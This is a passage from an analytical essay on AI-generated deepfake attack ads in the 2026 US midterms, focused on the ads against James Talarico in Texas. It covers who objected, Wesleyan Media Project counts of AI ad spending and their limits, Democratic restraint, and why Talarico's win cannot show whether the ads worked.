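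The NRSC's defense that the words were really Talarico's couldn't apply to this ad, because the fake Talarico hardly speaks and the ad instead fabricates his actions. Few viewers would conclude that a state representative performs operations, but some might conclude that he supported gender reassignment surgery for minors, which he had said in June he opposed. An AI label would not have corrected that belief, because viewers can know that the hospital scene is fake and still believe the claim about his position.

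Paxton's own campaign followed in September with "King James", in which a fake Talarico defaces a Bible with crayon and recites a rewritten Genesis. Paxton appears at the end and says he approved the message.

The script mixes real remarks with altered ones. Talarico did once call himself "a Christian who hates Christianity", but The Advocate points out that the ad omits his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus' teachings more radical than any political or economic philosophy. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) quotes the fake Talarico as having God say "let there be six genders". The real Talarico had spoken of six biological sexes in a discussion of chromosomes, so replacing "sexes" with "genders" turned a remark about biology into one about identity.

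Paxton's video was less accurate than the March ad. The NRSC's ad read posts that anyone could look up, and a careful viewer could guess that "so true" was not part of a tweet. Paxton's viewers had no such way to tell the real phrases from the rewritten ones, though the crayon was at least a clue that the scene was staged. Paxton's campaign did not respond when The Advocate asked why it had not used authentic video and Talarico's actual words.

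Critics in March complained that the label on the NRSC's ad was too faint and that the fake Talarico made remarks that, as Dale noted, nobody could trace to the real one. The three later sponsors who imitated it could easily have fixed both problems, but Citizens for Sanity dropped the label altogether, and all three invented more than the NRSC had.

### Who objected

Most of the people who complained about the later ads were Democrats or progressives. One exception was Frank DeVito, the conservative lawyer who called Talarico "awful" and had no partisan reason to defend him. In June, DeVito objected to using AI to show an opponent "saying or doing what he did not really say or do". Because he included "doing", his objection also covers the surgeon ad two months later. Common Dreams reported that others on the right were disturbed too, although some of Talarico's opponents boasted of winning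 the midterms by "programming boomers with AI brainrot ads".

Critics used harsher language in August. Amanda Moore, a journalist in Washington, wrote that using an AI version of a candidate in an ad "should result in jail time". Max Flugrath, who had advised Talarico in March to own his posts, called the "Daisy" remake "absolutely insane" and a sign of desperation. Raw Story also quotes Sophie Hurwitz of Mother Jones, who doubted the ad would work because Bob Dole had tried a "Daisy" remake about teenage drug use in 1996 and lost. Dole was running against a popular president in a good economy, so his defeat is weak evidence of whether his ad worked.

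Targets in other states had no more success. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, ran a series of deepfakes of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, getting beauty treatments, and didn't disclose the use of AI. Ossoff said the ad "should come down immediately", the same demand Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had made of the NRSC. In an ad by a Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, the AI disclosure was an invented quotation from the candidate's opponent, with a fake Josh Shapiro saying the ad was made with AI "thanks to big, beautiful data centers".

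A super PAC in Michigan labeled its ad much better than the NRSC had, with a written and a spoken notice. But the group fabricated far more, showing Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate, playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". It told CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in reporting about him and people connected with his campaign. The NRSC had defended the March ad similarly, but it could point to the posts. "Grounded in" is a much looser standard than "real words", and almost any fabrication about a politician could meet it.

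Dan Patrick came closest to backing down when he removed his AI ads after Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint. If he removed them because of the complaint, the threat of prosecution got ads taken down when criticism had not.

### Counting the AI ads

The best figures on how far AI ads spread come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) included the group's first count of these ads, and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated it in September. *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) announced the October count, which runs through October 11.

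| Count published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share | Ads with no AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 69% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 88% of spending | more than 70% |

The October figure for labels comes from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Shuham gives the Republican share and the project's estimate for the 2024 elections, which was only $50,000. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the final spending total at $187 million, with 90% of the ads from Republican-affiliated groups.

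The project counts an ad if a disclaimer in the ad mentions AI, if news media or the ad-tracking firm AdImpact report that it contains AI material, or if the project's coders suspect AI and its team confirms it. The count therefore includes ads that aren't deepfakes, such as those with an AI-generated backdrop or those that only used AI to enhance real footage. Spending figures are AdImpact's estimates for each ad.

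The project's directors call their total an undercount because no federal rule requires AI ads to carry a label and subtle uses of AI are hard to spot. Since the total measures spending, it can also understate ads that spread for free. A video like the March ad, which the NRSC posted to its own account, would add little to the total unless the committee also paid to promote it.

Some of the growth must come from better counting. In May the coders had only just started, and the project relied mostly on disclaimers and news reports. By September they were finding ads that nobody had reported. The change in method affects the labeling figures even more, because searching for disclaimers turns up labeled ads. The unlabeled share would have risen as coders watched more ads, even if campaigns had not changed their habits. The figures can't establish that disclosure got worse after the protest,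 but they give no sign that it got better. The $50,000 figure for 2024 is probably less complete too, but no plausible correction would bring it close to $137 million.

Campaigns also buy more of every kind of ad as an election approaches. In late May, AI ads made up about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races. By the end of October, spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), and the $137 million spent on AI ads would be about 2% of that. AI ads seem to have grown faster than advertising as a whole, though they remained a small part of it. The comparison is approximate because the two totals may not cover exactly the same races.

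The timing fits Kreps's prediction reasonably well. Of the 33 ads in the May count, 20 had first appeared since the beginning of April, within weeks of the March ad. But the technology was also becoming better and cheaper, and Paxton, Cornyn and the NRSC itself had all made AI fakes before March, so campaigns might have made the later ads without imitating anyone. The figures also can't rule out that the protest deterred a few campaigns, because they don't include ads that campaigns decided against making.

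### What Democrats did

Democrats also used AI fakery. Gavin Newsom posted a video of Trump and top officials crying in handcuffs. Axios reports that Jasmine Crockett used AI to inflate the size of the crowd in one of her ads during the Texas primary. Her campaign had avoided a direct answer when Texas media asked about it. Crockett's ad was more deceptive than Newsom's video, which was plainly a fantasy, because viewers had no reason to doubt the crowd and it exaggerated how much support she had, which voters care about. She also posted a video of herself, Trump and others as babies. Harry Dunn, a Democratic House candidate in Maryland, used AI for a few seconds of men in suits tossing golden basketballs at a carnival.

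Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% of the AI ads in the September count and 14% of the spending, or roughly $11 million, so Shuham's word for the party's attitude, "shunning", is a little strong. But none of the examples above is much like the March ad, in which a lifelike opponent talks to the camera for over a minute. Democrats avoided that tactic much more than they avoided AI in general.

This restraint was partly a matter of principle. The National Democratic Training Committee, which trains candidates and their staff, advises against fake videos of opponents because they undermine "democratic discourse and voter trust". More than 1,000 people have taken the course that includes this advice. The committee's founder, Kelly Dietrich, told Shuham in October that Democrats wanted to win honestly while "Republicans just want to win", though as a Democratic trainer he had a partisan interest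 in saying so.

But the committee launched the course in 2025, so the March ad can't have inspired it. Axios found other reasons for Democratic caution in April, including concern about privacy and operatives' fears for their jobs. By the autumn the party also had a tactical reason, because Talarico was using the Republicans' deepfakes against them in his own ads and a Democratic deepfake of Paxton would have undercut him.

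Democrats used AI more freely where voters would not see it. About 200 campaigns, from school board races to federal ones, used CampSight, a tool that monitors chatbots' answers about a candidate. It also suggests ways to improve those answers, such as publishing full policy proposals for the chatbots to find. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, whose advocacy arm operates CampSight, said the answers were influencing how candidates "think about their stance on a policy, too". This influence might change politicians' actual views, and voters are much less likely to hear about it than about a deepfake.

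The fundraising firm Authentic created a group of simulated small donors to test its emails on, then shelved the tool when their responses relied on stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color".

Kreps's prediction was therefore about half right for 2026. Her reasoning depends on campaigns fearing that they will fall behind if they don't copy their rivals, and the Democratic strategists who spoke to Shuham did not have that fear. She set no deadline, though, and a party that loses a close race because of a deepfake could easily change its mind.

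### What Talarico's win can show

Talarico defeated Paxton on November 3. He became the first Democrat to win a US Senate election in Texas since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026).

The size of Talarico's win is uncertain. *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) gave him 60% of the vote, but Newsweek published that figure at about 10 p.m. Texas time on election night, long before officials certify a count. That result would also differ greatly from late-summer polls. The three listed by The Advocate ranged from a five-point lead for Talarico to a one-point lead for Paxton.

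Talarico's win doesn't show that the deepfakes failed or that they caused a backlash, whatever the certified margin. He could have lost 20,000 votes because of the March ad and won anyway, or gained 20,000 and won by slightly more. Telling which happened would require knowing how he would have done without the ad, which a single election can't show.

Other Democrats also did well that night. *Texas election results* (Vasquez, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott, the three-term governor. The March ad wasn't about her, so something else was moving Texans toward Democrats. Talarico had also led the polling average for months, according to *James Talarico leads Ken Paxton in early Texas Senate returns* (Birenbaum and Guo, 2026).

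Talarico's opponent, Paxton, was an obvious part of the explanation. The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached Paxton in 2023 over allegations including bribery, and although the state Senate acquitted him, party leaders had warned that they could lose the seat if they nominated him. His wife had filed for divorce, citing adultery. Radcliffe thinks this background drove some moderate and college-educated Republicans to Talarico, who quoted scripture and courted churchgoers. She also points to the growth of diverse suburbs, where Beto O'Rourke gained ground in 2018, when he lost to Ted Cruz by only 2.6 points. Democrats argued that aggressive immigration raids had mobilized Hispanic voters. These explanations are plausible, but Radcliffe was writing on election night, and they are no better tested than the idea that the deepfakes backfired.

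Campaign spending makes the result harder to interpret. Forward Texas, the main super PAC supporting Talarico, raised about $88 million through mid-October, but only 27% of the $96 million spent on ads in the race between September 28 and October 11 favored him, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Most of the Republican money came from outside groups. Paxton's own campaign spent less than $1 million in those two weeks, while Talarico's spent $16.6 million. Outside groups pay more for each spot than candidates do, so the Republican advantage in ads seen by viewers was probably smaller than the spending figures suggest.

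Attack ads on this scale did not necessarily fail because their target won, though a Democrat could argue that they did. He might have won by more if Republicans had spent nothing. If he had lost, the same reasoning would imply that his own ads had failed.

Deck's post-election total measures what campaigns spent on AI ads, not the ads' effect on voters. Researchers could learn something about the television ads' effect by comparing neighboring Texas counties in different TV markets. People on either side of such a boundary are often similar but see different amounts of campaign advertising, so a consistent difference in how their votes changed would be some evidence of an effect. Researchers would still have difficulty separating the effect of deepfakes from that of ordinary attack ads that ran in the same weeks. The method would not work for the March ad, because anyone with an internet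 connection could watch it.
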